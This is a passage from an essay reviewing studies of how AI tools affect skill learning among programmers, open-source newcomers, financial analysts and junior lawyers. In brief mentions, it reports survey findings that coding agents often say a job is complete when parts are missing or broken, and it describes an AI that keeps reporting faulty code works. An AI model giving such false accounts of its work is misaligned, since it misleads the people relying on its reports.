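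Anyone who has built a few of these models knows to check that line first. If the system had set *g* at 5%, the total would have been about $2,053 million, or 40% more. That rate is too high because the formula applies it forever, and a company that always grows faster than the economy would eventually become larger than the economy. But 5% doesn't look outlandish, and the company may well have grown faster than that last year. A beginner who has never changed that cell and watched the total jump could easily spend an hour checking the year-two forecast instead.

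Investment is a subtler problem. Suppose the $100 million cash flow in the final year is based on the company spending $20 million on new equipment while its existing equipment loses $30 million of value. A company can do that for a few years, but it can't keep growing that way forever because it would run out of machines. Raising the spending to $30 million cuts the final cash flow to $90 million and reduces the present value of the terminal value by about $112 million, before allowing for any extra equipment that growth requires. A check for broken formulas would miss this problem because the formula and arithmetic were correct. An analyst who has built the schedule of equipment and depreciation by hand has had to connect spending with depreciation and is more likely to compare them.

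Experience also makes people suspicious of a financial model that looks too clean. A company's assets must equal its debts and other obligations plus the owners' share, and models usually include a cell that shows a warning when they don't. New analysts can spend an evening looking for the error, and they learn that typing in one number to absorb the difference clears the warning. Someone who has been tempted to do this knows to look for a typed-in number where there should be a formula.

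Other mistakes take little experience to find, such as treating the $1,462 million as the value of the company's shares. That figure is the value of the whole business, including the part that belongs to its lenders, so if the company has $400 million of debt and no spare cash, its shares are worth $1,062 million. Finance textbooks explain this, and a checklist or a second AI system could catch it. They could probably catch the errors in the growth rate and the equipment spending too, once somebody thinks to include them.

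The strongest reason to have juniors build models by hand is that it can help them catch errors that aren't on any checklist. An analyst might learn most of this from the first five models, so juniors wouldn't need to build many. A bank could test whether this works by giving the same flawed model to analysts who have built several and to analysts who have only reviewed AI-built ones, then counting the errors each group finds.

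## Programmers learning an unfamiliar library with an AI assistant

The consultants who used ChatGPT for data science had little reason to learn the skills themselves. Programmers usually need to understand the tools they build with, because they may later have to fix what they built. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how an AI assistant affects this kind of learning. They gave 52 programmers two small jobs that required a library none of them had used, let half use the assistant, and then quizzed everyone without it. Shen did the research on an Anthropic fellowship and Tamkin works at the company, so any commercial bias should have favoured the assistant.

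### The experiment

A library is a package of ready-made code that other programs build on, and programmers have to learn new ones throughout their careers. The study used Trio, a Python library for asynchronous programs, which can run other tasks while waiting for something such as a reply from a server. The participants came from a crowd-working platform and received a flat $150. All had more than a year's experience with Python, used it at least weekly and had tried AI coding tools.

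The participants had at most 35 minutes for both tasks. The first was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run, and the second was to fetch records and handle missing ones. Both groups had instructions, short explanations of the concepts and web search. The 26 people in the AI group could also chat with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which had access to their code and would write a complete, correct solution if they asked. The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points.

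The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. The paper reports this as 17%, although 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% and 67%. The gap was 0.738 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did worse than about three quarters of the people without it. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about once in a hundred tries (*p* = 0.010). The AI group was about two minutes faster, which could easily be chance (*p* = 0.391). But everyone with AI finished the second task, while four people in the control group ran out of time.

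Shen and Tamkin struggled to find programmers who would work without AI. In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and about a quarter did in the second, despite stricter warnings. They then switched to a platform that let them watch screen recordings.

The quiz tested understanding of Trio's concepts, code reading, and debugging (finding and explaining errors). The gap was widest in debugging and narrowest in code reading. This is worrying because debugging is the closest of the three to checking code, which requires knowing what each line does but also noticing when the program does the wrong thing and working out which line is responsible.

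For example, an AI system might write a Trio program that should wait two seconds before printing a greeting, but leave out "await" before the call to sleep. The line still looks sensible. Python creates the pause but never runs it, so the greeting appears immediately, along with a warning that something was never awaited. A programmer who has made this mistake before will know where to look, while one who hasn't may notice the wrong timing without knowing the cause. An AI system could find this error in seconds, but debugging skill matters more when the program gives no warning and the AI that wrote it keeps reporting that it works.

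### Learning by fixing errors

Shen and Tamkin think the control group, which worked without AI, learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median was three errors in the control group and one in the AI group. Ten of the twelve people who finished both tasks without an error had the assistant.

Some errors forced people to understand Trio, though many were typing mistakes that taught them nothing about it. Trio needs a function that it can run later, but beginners often run the function themselves and pass Trio the result, which produces an error. To fix it, they have to understand the difference between passing a function and passing its result, which is central to how the library works. The control group made many more errors of this kind.

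This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it separately. The Trio errors also matched topics on the quiz, so the control group had in effect practised some of the questions. That advantage is fair if Trio users need to know those topics, but the quiz scores may exaggerate how much better the control group would do on other problems.

The programmer who blogs as jenniferplusplus raises another doubt in *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*. Some people in the AI group repeatedly asked the assistant to find their errors. They spent the longest on the tasks and saw plenty of errors, yet had the lowest scores. This is a good objection to the idea that encountering errors is enough to learn. It is a weaker objection to the idea that people learn by fixing errors themselves, since these participants had the assistant do that. Another group met many errors, fixed them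 alone and scored well.

### Six patterns of use

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation then comprehension | Had AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
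| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| AI delegation | Had AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Kept asking AI to find errors or confirm the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

This table is a weak basis for advice. The groups have between two and seven members and include only 24 of the 26 people, and the best-scoring group has just two. More importantly, the participants chose how to use the assistant. Stronger programmers may have been more likely to ask about concepts, and struggling ones to paste in error messages, so both might have scored much the same however they used it. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that the analysis doesn't show that the patterns caused the scores.

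The seven people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the control group and took no longer. If a trial assigned people to work that way and got the same result, it would suggest that beginners can use an assistant and still learn, as long as they write the code themselves. Retyping the assistant's code doesn't seem to help. The nine people who copied it by hand did no better on the quiz than those who pasted it.

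### Testing the result

Of the 52 participants, 29 had been coding for seven years or more and only four for less than four years, although Anthropic's summary describes them as "mostly junior". They were new to Trio but already knew how to program, so the experiment shows that AI can keep a competent programmer from learning an unfamiliar tool. That is only a small part of what never-skilling would mean for a new graduate. The control group did better at every level of experience, but the least experienced level had only two people in each group.

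True beginners might lose more, because they have less related knowledge to fall back on, or they might lose less, because without help they could get stuck before learning anything. Something like this happened in the last pilot, where 60% of the control group finished both tasks, compared with 90% of the AI group. Participants were struggling with ordinary Python syntax unrelated to Trio, so the main study included hints about it.

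jenniferplusplus considers the comparison unfair for a related reason. Everyone worked under time pressure in a browser-based editor that apparently lacked the usual aids, such as automatic code completion, and only the AI group had something to make up for it. So the study compared having tools with not having them, and the blogger concludes that it can't show whether AI harms learning. That goes too far. Worse tools and more stress should have lowered the control group's scores, yet they scored higher. The criticism does show that the control group was not working the way programmers worked before AI.

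In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but questions whether they learn less overall. If AI users learn 75% as much from each task, they can learn the same amount by doing a third more tasks. He also calculates that the AI users were 25% faster, excluding those who spent their time retyping the AI's code. In this experiment, the extra speed would not have made up for the lost learning. The four people who delegated everything took 19.5 minutes, against the 23 the paper reports for the control group, so they could have done about 18% more tasks in the same time, but their scores were more than 25 percentage points lower. Today's tools are much faster, so the speed advantage is probably larger now, but people may also learn less per task because they do less of the work.

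Incentives are harder to assess. The researchers told participants to expect a quiz but also to work as fast as they could, and paid them the same however much they learned. An employee who will need Trio again next week has more reason to understand it, but many employees also have deadlines.

The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered later. The gap might have shrunk as the control group forgot what they had learned, or widened if they remembered more because they had worked for it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), undergraduates who studied a new topic and wrote an essay with AI did better on unaided tests than those who worked without it, both immediately and a week later. Understanding a topic well enough to write about it is quite different from getting a program to run, but the result suggests that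 using AI doesn't always harm learning.

### When an agent writes the code

A chat assistant still leaves its user with some work, such as deciding what to ask and where to put the answer. A coding agent takes an instruction, edits the files itself and returns a finished change. Shen and Tamkin expected agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up. In it, 54 computer science students built a web page for a variant of noughts and crosses where each player places two symbols per turn on a five-by-five board. One group used an agent that edited their files. The other used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both systems ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

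Students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements, but then did much worse on 12 questions about their own code (*d* above 0.80). In a further task, all the students had to add features to their page, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did about as well as the others but had started from more complete code. When the researchers adjusted for this difference, the agent group's small advantage reversed.

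These students weren't beginners either, as they had been coding for about five years on average. The result is in the same direction as Shen and Tamkin's, but this study measured whether students understood the code they had just submitted, not whether they had learned a skill they could use elsewhere. Half of the questions required students to recall their code without looking at it, whereas someone checking code would normally have it on the screen. The agent group did worse on three of the four types of question. The exception was predicting how the page would behave if a piece of code changed, which is arguably the type most like checking. The study is therefore better evidence that agent users don't know their own code than that they couldn't check it.

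Careful reviewing seemed to help. The seven students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time averaged 78% on the questions, while the six who sometimes let changes through by sending the next request averaged 62%. The careful reviewers also knew somewhat more about web programming to begin with, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. If larger studies confirm this, having juniors read everything an agent produces will not fully replace having them write some of it.

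The agent also made it harder to tell who was good at programming. In the chatbot group, students who knew more beforehand built better pages. With the agent, nearly everyone built a good page, and only their answers to the questions showed who knew more. Experienced developers' performance with AI can also differ from their understanding. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot, one produced a solution that passed 112 of 136 tests but couldn't explain it. Another's solution passed only 31, but that developer explained it well. The two measures agreed for the other eight, so such cases may not be typical.

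### Years of practice on Codeforces

Becoming an expert takes years, so an hour-long experiment is a poor measure of it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) used records from 2018 to 2025 to follow 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where people practise programming problems and enter contests that give them a rating. Some of them also competed in the finals of two international competitions, one for university teams and one for secondary school pupils, where contestants are supervised and can't use AI.

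Yao distinguishes two ways of practising with AI. In the *substitute* mode, the AI solves the problem and the user skips the practice. In the *complement* mode, the AI gives hints or explanations and the user still does the work. The finished solution may look the same either way, so the difference should show only when people have to perform without AI.

Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for indirect signs of it: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick retries after a failure. Among users who had not reached the supervised finals, those who showed this pattern more strongly improved less after ChatGPT's release. A pattern one standard deviation stronger was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6% of the average gain of 300. Among finalists, there was no clear relationship between the pattern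 and improvement. Among university finalists who had started competing since AI coding tools appeared, those whose practice shifted further towards the pattern were on teams that scored slightly higher. A shift one standard deviation larger was associated with about 0.16 more problems solved, compared with an average of 4.8 for teams in this group.

Yao's explanation is that the qualifying rounds, which also prohibit AI, keep out people who let it replace their practice, while those who get through use it to practise better. This would fit the split between Shen and Tamkin's high and low scorers.

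But Yao infers the two modes from whether a person reached the finals, rather than observing them, so the same behaviour counts as harmful in one group and helpful in the other. The finalists may simply be more talented or have better coaches. The result for university teams is based on 67 people, and the contrast between finalists and others is fragile, because when Yao included users who practised less, finalists with a stronger pattern improved less too.

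It is also uncertain whether the pattern reflects AI use. Practice did not change abruptly when ChatGPT came out, and first-attempt successes rose most on fairly hard problems, where AI would have been least likely to help. Yao acknowledges most of these problems and calls the findings associations. The findings add some evidence that small losses can persist for years, but to establish that the way people use AI matters, researchers need to assign it at random, as some experiments with school pupils have done.

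### What junior programmers do now

Agents now write most of the code at leading AI companies, so programmers there spend more of their time telling agents what to build and checking the results. Developers interviewed in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said that before the agent started, they planned the job with it and listed things it must not do. They then steered it as it worked and looked for mistakes afterwards.

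*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey that asked Microsoft developers what AI let them do that they couldn't do before. Of 331 responses, 45% described doing familiar work faster and 37% described work that had been out of reach, often because the person lacked the skills. Another 12% described new work, such as directing agents and setting standards for them. The researchers warn that developers could become "hollow orchestrators" who approve work they can no longer judge. The survey recorded what people said they could do, so it can't show how often developers approve work they can't judge. It wasn't specifically about juniors, although 77 respondents had five years or less in the industry.

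Beginners may not be ready for the demands of supervising agents. In a survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers said agents reduced their workload, but 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they had not written. Forty-one percent said agents often told them a job was complete when parts were missing or broken, and 39% said they often got output that was plausible but wrong.

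Giving an AI assistant good instructions also takes knowledge. Alenezi (2026), in *Educating the Agentic Engineer*, describes an experiment with beginning students whose requests to an AI system had failed. Replacing their informal wording with the correct technical terms mostly didn't help. The results depended on whether the students had said what the program would receive, what it should produce and how it should handle unusual cases. Programmers have traditionally learned to think of unusual cases by seeing their own programs fail on them.

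Senior staff now use AI to do the tasks that used to teach this. For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers in South Korea in March 2026, along with eight students and recent graduates who had not yet started work. Most of the seniors said AI now handled routine coding, documentation and first attempts at debugging, so they no longer needed to give these tasks to juniors. A start-up founder said he had let many juniors go in the second half of 2025 and noticed "no impact whatsoever". He also said nobody had solved the problem of where the next senior engineers would come from.

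That founder's firm illustrates the loss of entry-level posts. The students were worried about something closer to a loss of practice, which had begun before they were hired. One student got the same grade in two similar courses, but felt he had learned much more in the one whose assignments AI couldn't do. He had tried to do his assignments alone, but gave up when everyone else was using ChatGPT and getting nearly perfect scores.

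Working conditions may matter as much as good intentions. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who had come to rely on AI's judgment and returned to their own only after their project's conditions changed. The researchers conclude that teaching juniors to evaluate AI output might not be enough if they feel they have no autonomy at work. Employers directly control pressure to deliver and requirements to use AI, two of the conditions the researchers identify.

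One of the seniors in South Korea, who worked at a large company, said that juniors there still did much the same work and learned much the same things as before, but now with AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes protect juniors at large firms, whereas start-ups assign work in whatever way is fastest. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests largely on one engineer's view of what juniors were learning, and Yu and Moon did not interview any juniors at that company.

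## Mentoring newcomers in open-source software

People without a programming job can still practise on real software through open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and change. A newcomer submits a proposed change (a *pull request*), and a maintainer reviews it and decides whether to merge it. Many projects label easy tasks "good first issues" to help newcomers find work they can learn from.

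Training a newcomer is a worse deal for the teacher in open-source software than in most jobs. Loris Cro, who works for the foundation behind the programming language Zig, explains in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (2026) that maintainers could often make a change themselves with less effort than it takes to help a newcomer finish it. The foundation helps newcomers anyway. Cro writes that maintainers "bet on the contributor, not on the contents of their first PR", because newcomers bring most of their value later, once they know the code and the team trusts them.

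Google Summer of Code has organised this kind of teaching since 2005. Newcomers propose a project to a participating organisation, and those selected receive a stipend to work on it for several months with a volunteer mentor. Some later return as mentors. The Rust Project (2025), which develops another programming language, reported that some of that year's participants had kept contributing after their projects ended. The programme would weaken if participants no longer learned enough to mentor others, or if mentors stopped volunteering.

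Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Mentorship, Interrupted*, looked for signs of both. They searched the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and found 15 relevant threads, with 194 replies from mentors at 25 organisations. All the threads dated from March 2025 or later. In June and July 2026 they interviewed 15 mentors and administrators, chosen to include both enthusiasts and opponents of AI. They did not interview any mentees, so their findings about mentees' learning are based on the mentors' impressions. People with complaints may also have been more likely to write to the list. Three of the authors work at Google, which runs the programme.

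### Choosing applicants

Applicants used to show what they could do by completing starter tasks and writing a proposal. AI can now do both for them. One mentor received proposals that still contained the chatbot's line "here is the proposal you asked for". Another chose an applicant whose proposal looked fine, then found that the applicant couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. A third mentor's organisation had set tasks of varying difficulty to tell applicants apart, but the tasks no longer did this well, so mentors had to meet more applicants in person. The students in the previous section who built web pages with a coding agent were hard to tell apart for the same reason, since nearly all of them produced a good page whatever they knew.

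Mentors also lose evidence of what a beginner has misunderstood. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, quote a mentor who used to see from a contributor's code what had confused them and which design decisions they had found hard. "Now these gaps are smeared by LLM", the mentor wrote. A clumsy first attempt used to show a mentor where to start teaching, and a polished one from a chatbot doesn't. (The two studies share some authors and both draw on mentors' mailing lists, so they are not fully independent.)

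Some organisations now give more weight to an applicant's record of merged changes and replies to reviewers over the preceding months. One mentor didn't mind an AI-written application from someone with a good record. Other organisations ask applicants to write code while sharing their screen. A long record is harder to fake than a proposal, but it favours people who can afford to work unpaid before they apply. Beane saw something similar in surgery, where residents who could already operate got more time at the robot.

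The Rust Project (2026) received 96 proposals, 50% more than the year before, and "somewhat struggled" with AI-generated ones, but found the problem manageable. Its mentors already considered their past interactions with each applicant. Google accepted 13 of its projects, including three by people who had taken part the year before. Mentors' time was scarce for reasons unrelated to AI. The Rust Project turned down some great proposals largely because it had too few mentors, and had to cancel some projects because several mentors had lost their funding.

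### Less teaching and more checking

Once a project starts, mentors learn how a mentee thinks mainly from the mentee's questions and from discussing their code. Some mentees now ask AI instead, though one mentor thought AI helped them ask more nuanced questions. Another said reviews went better when you knew what the person had been thinking. But contributors sent back an AI-generated answer when one mentor asked why they had made a change.

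Some mentors also worried that mentees were missing out on debugging. One said that working through a fault with a contributor took "serious mental effort" and that both of them had learned from it. A mentee who hands the fault to AI skips this. One mentee told their mentor that they couldn't submit more work until their AI usage limit reset. The worry is reasonable, since Shen and Tamkin's AI users also fell furthest behind in debugging. Google's *Guidance for GSoC Contributors using AI tooling in GSoC 2026* is inconsistent on this point. It lists harm to learning as the concern mentors raised most often, but also includes debugging among the tedious "grunt" work that contributors can hand to AI.

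Reviewing takes longer too. One mentor could no longer assume that a human had looked at the code before submitting it. Another received 5,000-line pull requests from people who expected a review within two days. A third ran extra tests whenever a contributor disclosed using AI, and guessed that reviews took "maybe 20, 30%" longer. This is only one mentor's estimate, and that mentor strongly disagreed that they felt positive about AI tools in open source. Mentors also had to track whether mentees followed the AI rules, and some were unsure whether to fail those who broke them.

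The extra work can drive mentors away. One interviewee's organisation withdrew from the programme because it couldn't handle the demands AI created. Afroz and colleagues quote a message about several groups within the Python community taking the year off because of burnout. But neither study counted how many mentors left or how many mentees went on to become mentors, so they don't show that the cycle has slowed. Most 2025 mentees have hardly had time to come back as mentors.

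AI also saved mentors some work. It gave contributors immediate feedback on their code, though one mentor found that it caught syntax errors but missed mistakes that take knowledge of the project to spot. The same mentor used it to prepare introductory material and answer newcomers' questions quickly. Another relied on AI for meeting transcripts and summaries of pull requests, and would have struggled to find the time to mentor without them. Even the mentor who gave the 20–30% estimate used GitHub Copilot to review larger changes, because it was better than people at spotting security problems and subtle bugs. As these tools improve, they may save mentors more time than they take up, but they do less to help mentors find out what their mentees understand.

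### Newcomers in other projects

Records from many projects show that newcomers are having a harder time, but not how much of this is due to AI. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) followed 37 popular projects from July 2021 to June 2025. Maintainers labelled 0.91% of issues as good first issues before January 2024 and 0.63% afterwards. Newcomers kept attempting about 27% of these issues, but maintainers merged 42.2% of the attempts in the last year of the study, down from 61.9% two years earlier.

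Some of that fall may be temporary, because the final year's rate could reach 52.8% if maintainers merge every request that was still open. "Newcomer" meant anyone new to a project, including experienced programmers. Hoshikawa and colleagues describe the link with AI as anecdotal. Two projects cut back on starter labels around the time they acted against spam, but most projects that used the labels showed no clear trend.

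Afroz and colleagues studied 294 projects in 2025, when using AI to contribute became routine, and compared that year's figures with predictions based on 2023 and 2024. Contributors sent about 7% more pull requests than predicted. The share of pull requests that maintainers merged was 18% lower than predicted (about nine percentage points) for people who contributed to a project only once, but only about 3% lower for repeat contributors. This is what one would expect if AI had made it easy for strangers to send in poor code. But the researchers couldn't see who had used AI, and they had no comparison group of projects unaffected by it, so another change in 2025 could be responsible.

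Genuine beginners may suffer from how maintainers react to the many low-quality, AI-generated pull requests that projects now receive. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) covers 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as "AI slop". The monthly number rose from a handful at most in early 2025 to 335 in July 2026, although some of the increase may reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop". Half of the rejected requests were closed within about six hours. Maintainers most often gave no reason, and in 117 cases they said only that the work looked AI-generated.

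Raskin and colleagues warn that some of these requests may have come from inexperienced people. Only 4% of the people who submitted them protested, which suggests that few were mislabeled, but a discouraged beginner might also just leave. A beginner whose work is closed without comment gets none of the feedback that made the task worth doing. Still, the researchers found marked requests in only 76 of the 10,000 projects they searched, and over 40% of those requests came from two projects. Other projects may reject AI-generated work without using the label.

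### Who wrote the code, and who understands it

Projects have responded by writing rules, and Xing and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Rules about *authorship*, such as a ban on AI-written code or a duty to disclose it, depend on whether AI wrote the code. Rules about *understanding* require contributors to be able to explain what they submit, however they produced it.

Mentors can't reliably enforce rules about AI-written code. One mentor, whose project bans AI, said it was "next to impossible" to attribute code to AI with confidence. Mentors look for clues such as emoji, outdated dependencies or unusually large changes, but beginners can produce all of these without AI. Disclosure depends on contributors' honesty, and only 14% of the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues studied disclosed AI use at the outset, though good work with disclosed AI use would have been less likely to end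 up in their sample.

Rules that contributors must understand their code are easier to enforce because the mentor only has to ask. When code looks AI-generated, one mentor asks "Why did you choose to do it this way" and how the contributor checked it. If the contributor can't answer, the mentor knows there is a problem without having to prove where the code came from. The mentor also finds out what to teach next, so asking these questions, unlike checking for emoji, is a form of teaching.

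These rules have weaknesses too. Contributors can paste the mentor's question into a chatbot, as some did, and better models will give more convincing answers. Live conversations, like university oral exams, are harder to fake, but they take more of the mentor's time. A good explanation also shows only that the contributor understands this change. They may still need help to write the next one or to find a fault in it.

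Cro defends Zig's outright ban on AI and thinks people who call it unenforceable have missed the point. Zig gets more pull requests than its core team can review, so it has to choose which newcomers to invest in, and Cro considers AI users a bad bet. Most of the AI-based contributions Zig received were poor, and some contributors who denied using AI revealed it in later discussion. The ban is a sensible way to ration reviewers' attention if AI use predicts a poor contributor. But Zig could count only the AI-based contributions it recognised, and anyone who used AI well without saying so would have looked like a good contributor working without it.

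LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, combines the two approaches. Contributors may use any tools they like if they review the output themselves and can answer questions about it, but *Forbid AI use for "good first issue" issues* (2025) prohibited AI on good first issues. Maintainers choose these issues to help newcomers get to know the code, and they are generally not urgent, so a correct fix that teaches nobody anything is worth little to the project. The exception is no easier to enforce than Zig's ban, but honest beginners at least know which tasks they should do themselves. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) suggests a milder version, in which newcomers work out their own approach before asking AI for code and later do a follow-up task without it.

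Outright bans are unusual. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, examined 281 AI policies, mostly from popular projects. Of these, 83.3% allowed or encouraged AI for writing code and 14.9% prohibited it. About half required disclosure, and 67.3% required a high level of human involvement, such as understanding, reviewing or testing the code. Xing and colleagues say that most policies are built on authorship, which seems a little overstated given that last figure. More than a quarter of the policies, including some that welcomed AI-written code, prohibited AI in comments and discussions. That makes sense if maintainers use those conversations to find out what a contributor understands.

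Google lets each organisation in Summer of Code set its own rules on AI use, so applicants have to learn a different set for each one. For example, Jenkins accepts AI for research and polishing text, while Eclipse SW360 says applicants should never have it write an entire proposal. Some mentors want Google to provide shared guidance and a standard disclosure form, which would save each organisation some work.

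The main obstacle to testing contributors' understanding is the work it takes. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 open-source practitioners which measures their projects were likely to adopt. Two thirds said they would probably check that contributors understood their work, but slightly more favoured stricter automated tests (73%) or closing suspicious submissions without review (71%), both of which take less effort. Only 34% expected to spread the work of sorting submissions among more people, the least popular of the 11 options. Xing and colleagues advise organisations to estimate how much checking their rules will require and to accept fewer newcomers if mentors are overloaded. Accepting fewer might keep mentors from quitting and spare some newcomers a loss of practice, but others would lose the chance of a post.

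## Junior lawyers when AI does research, review and first drafts

Unlike open-source mentors, who teach newcomers in their own time, commercial law firms could bill clients by the hour for much of the work new lawyers learned from. AI can now do some of that work in a fraction of the time, so firms stand to lose both the practice it gave juniors and the income that paid for it.

### What the routine tasks taught

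In a large lawsuit, each side has to hand over documents that bear on the dispute. Junior lawyers read thousands of emails and mark which are relevant and which are *privileged*, meaning they contain confidential legal advice and can stay private. Company takeovers involve similar work called *due diligence*, in which juniors check the target company's contracts for risks, such as a clause that lets its main supplier end the contract if the company is sold. Juniors learn what such clauses look like and how people in a business write when they don't expect a lawyer to read their emails. Most of that learning probably comes early in a review, which can last for weeks.

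Citation checking means looking up every case a draft relies on to confirm that it exists, supports the point and is still good law. Part of the job is formatting, which is codified knowledge. American law reviews test students on it, and *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) tested an AI model on those exams. Juniors learn more from checking the cases themselves. A junior who finds that a quotation comes from a dissenting judge, or that a later court has narrowed the ruling, becomes harder to mislead. Legal research is much like debugging in that juniors read many cases that turn out to be irrelevant and gradually learn how an area of law fits together.

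Junior lawyers learn from the corrections to their first drafts. Suppose a junior drafts a force majeure clause, which excuses a company from performing a contract when something like a flood or a war prevents it. The clause is sound, but the client is the buyer, so the partner adds a right to cancel if the supplier still can't deliver after 60 days. The junior learns to ask whom a clause favours. If AI writes the draft and the partner corrects it directly, the client gets the same contract, but the junior doesn't learn to ask that question.

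Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins argue in *The training crisis* (Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, 2026) that lawyers develop judgment by drafting hundreds of clauses, sitting in dozens of negotiations and having a senior partner heavily criticize their work and explain why. In *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (2026), Cline calls errors and redlines "the mechanism through which expertise is produced". This is plausible, but neither essay measures how much any one task contributes. Measuring it would be hard because, as Thomson Reuters points out, the profession has no agreed definition of legal judgment.

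### How clients paid for juniors to learn

The economist Luis Garicano writes in Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* that a law firm can bill a first-year lawyer's contract review at $400–600 an hour. That covers the junior's salary while they learn. Clients had long resented these fees. In a 2011 survey by the Association of Corporate Counsel for *The Wall Street Journal*, more than a fifth of companies' legal departments said they refused to pay for first- or second-year lawyers on at least some matters.

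AI gives clients a stronger argument against paying for many hours of junior work. Thomson Reuters reports that Barclay Blair, who leads AI innovation at the law firm DLA Piper, said due diligence on some financial contracts had fallen from 15–20 hours to two, and might fall to zero. At $500 an hour, the fee would drop from $7,500–10,000 to $1,000. The junior gets two hours of practice at most, presumably spent checking what the software found.

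Thomson Reuters reports that some clients demand that firms use AI and then refuse to pay for work done with it. Norton Rose Fulbright told Bloomberg Government (*AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*) that it bills only the hours its lawyers work, so clients keep any savings. Other clients forbid AI on their matters. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) assumes in its economic model that clients are more likely to forbid AI when more is at stake. If that is right, some manual work will survive in the most valuable cases, though those clients may also be the least willing to have a beginner do it.

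So far the biggest firms have not lost money. Zhang and colleagues report that revenue at the 100 highest-earning American firms grew 13% in 2025. Billable hours at 50 of those firms rose only 0.1%, while the rates clients paid rose about 9%. These firms can afford to train juniors without billing clients for it, but they have less reason to do so now that an hour of practice costs them money instead of earning it.

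Some of the work may be leaving law firms altogether. One person at the conference where Blair spoke said that clients were using AI to do work they used to send to law firms. Employment figures don't show this yet. Employers outside the legal industry had 28.7% of privately employed American lawyers in 2019 and 29.0% in 2024. However, in-house lawyers could use AI to take on more work without new hiring, and the figures stop before the most capable tools arrived.

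### Trials with law students

Most experiments on AI and legal work have measured how well people perform while using AI. The earliest randomised trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), had law students do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. It involved 60 students and four tasks, including a contract and a client memo, according to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*. The students worked much faster with AI, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

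Better tools helped more in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, a trial by Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at Minnesota, and his co-authors. They tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources before it answers. The trial had 127 participants, according to Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*. Time savings ranged from 12% to 37%, and o1-preview improved quality more than Vincent did, according to the review *AI and jobs* (2025).

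Chen and Bao (2026), in *Training for Technology*, gave 164 law students a legal issue-spotting exam. Students given access to AI without training did no better than students without access. About ten minutes of training raised the share who used AI from 26% to 41%, and trained students scored 0.27 grade points higher than untrained students with access, or about a third of a letter grade.

One trial, published in 2026 by Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz as *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, did take AI away after the first task. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?* describes the design in detail. About 100 second- and third-year law students at Minnesota played junior lawyers researching an obscure topic, restrictions that stay attached to personal property after a sale. They had up to 75 minutes to write a memo explaining the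 rule from five sources. Half used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half worked alone. Then, without AI, everyone answered six multiple-choice questions from memory and spent up to an hour writing a second memo that applied the rule to a client's situation. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

The AI group did 50–70% better on the first memo, according to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*. They also did better on the second, which they wrote without AI, although the researchers had expected them to do worse once they lost the tool. Their comprehension was no worse. Schwarcz said on the American Arbitration Association's podcast *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the advantage on the second memo disappears when the researchers control for the quality of the first. He concludes that AI helped students understand the rule and that this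 understanding lasted.

Another possible reason is that students could consult their first memo while writing the second, and the AI group had better first memos. That would produce the same pattern even if the AI group understood no more than the others. The multiple-choice questions test understanding more directly, but six questions are too few to detect small differences.

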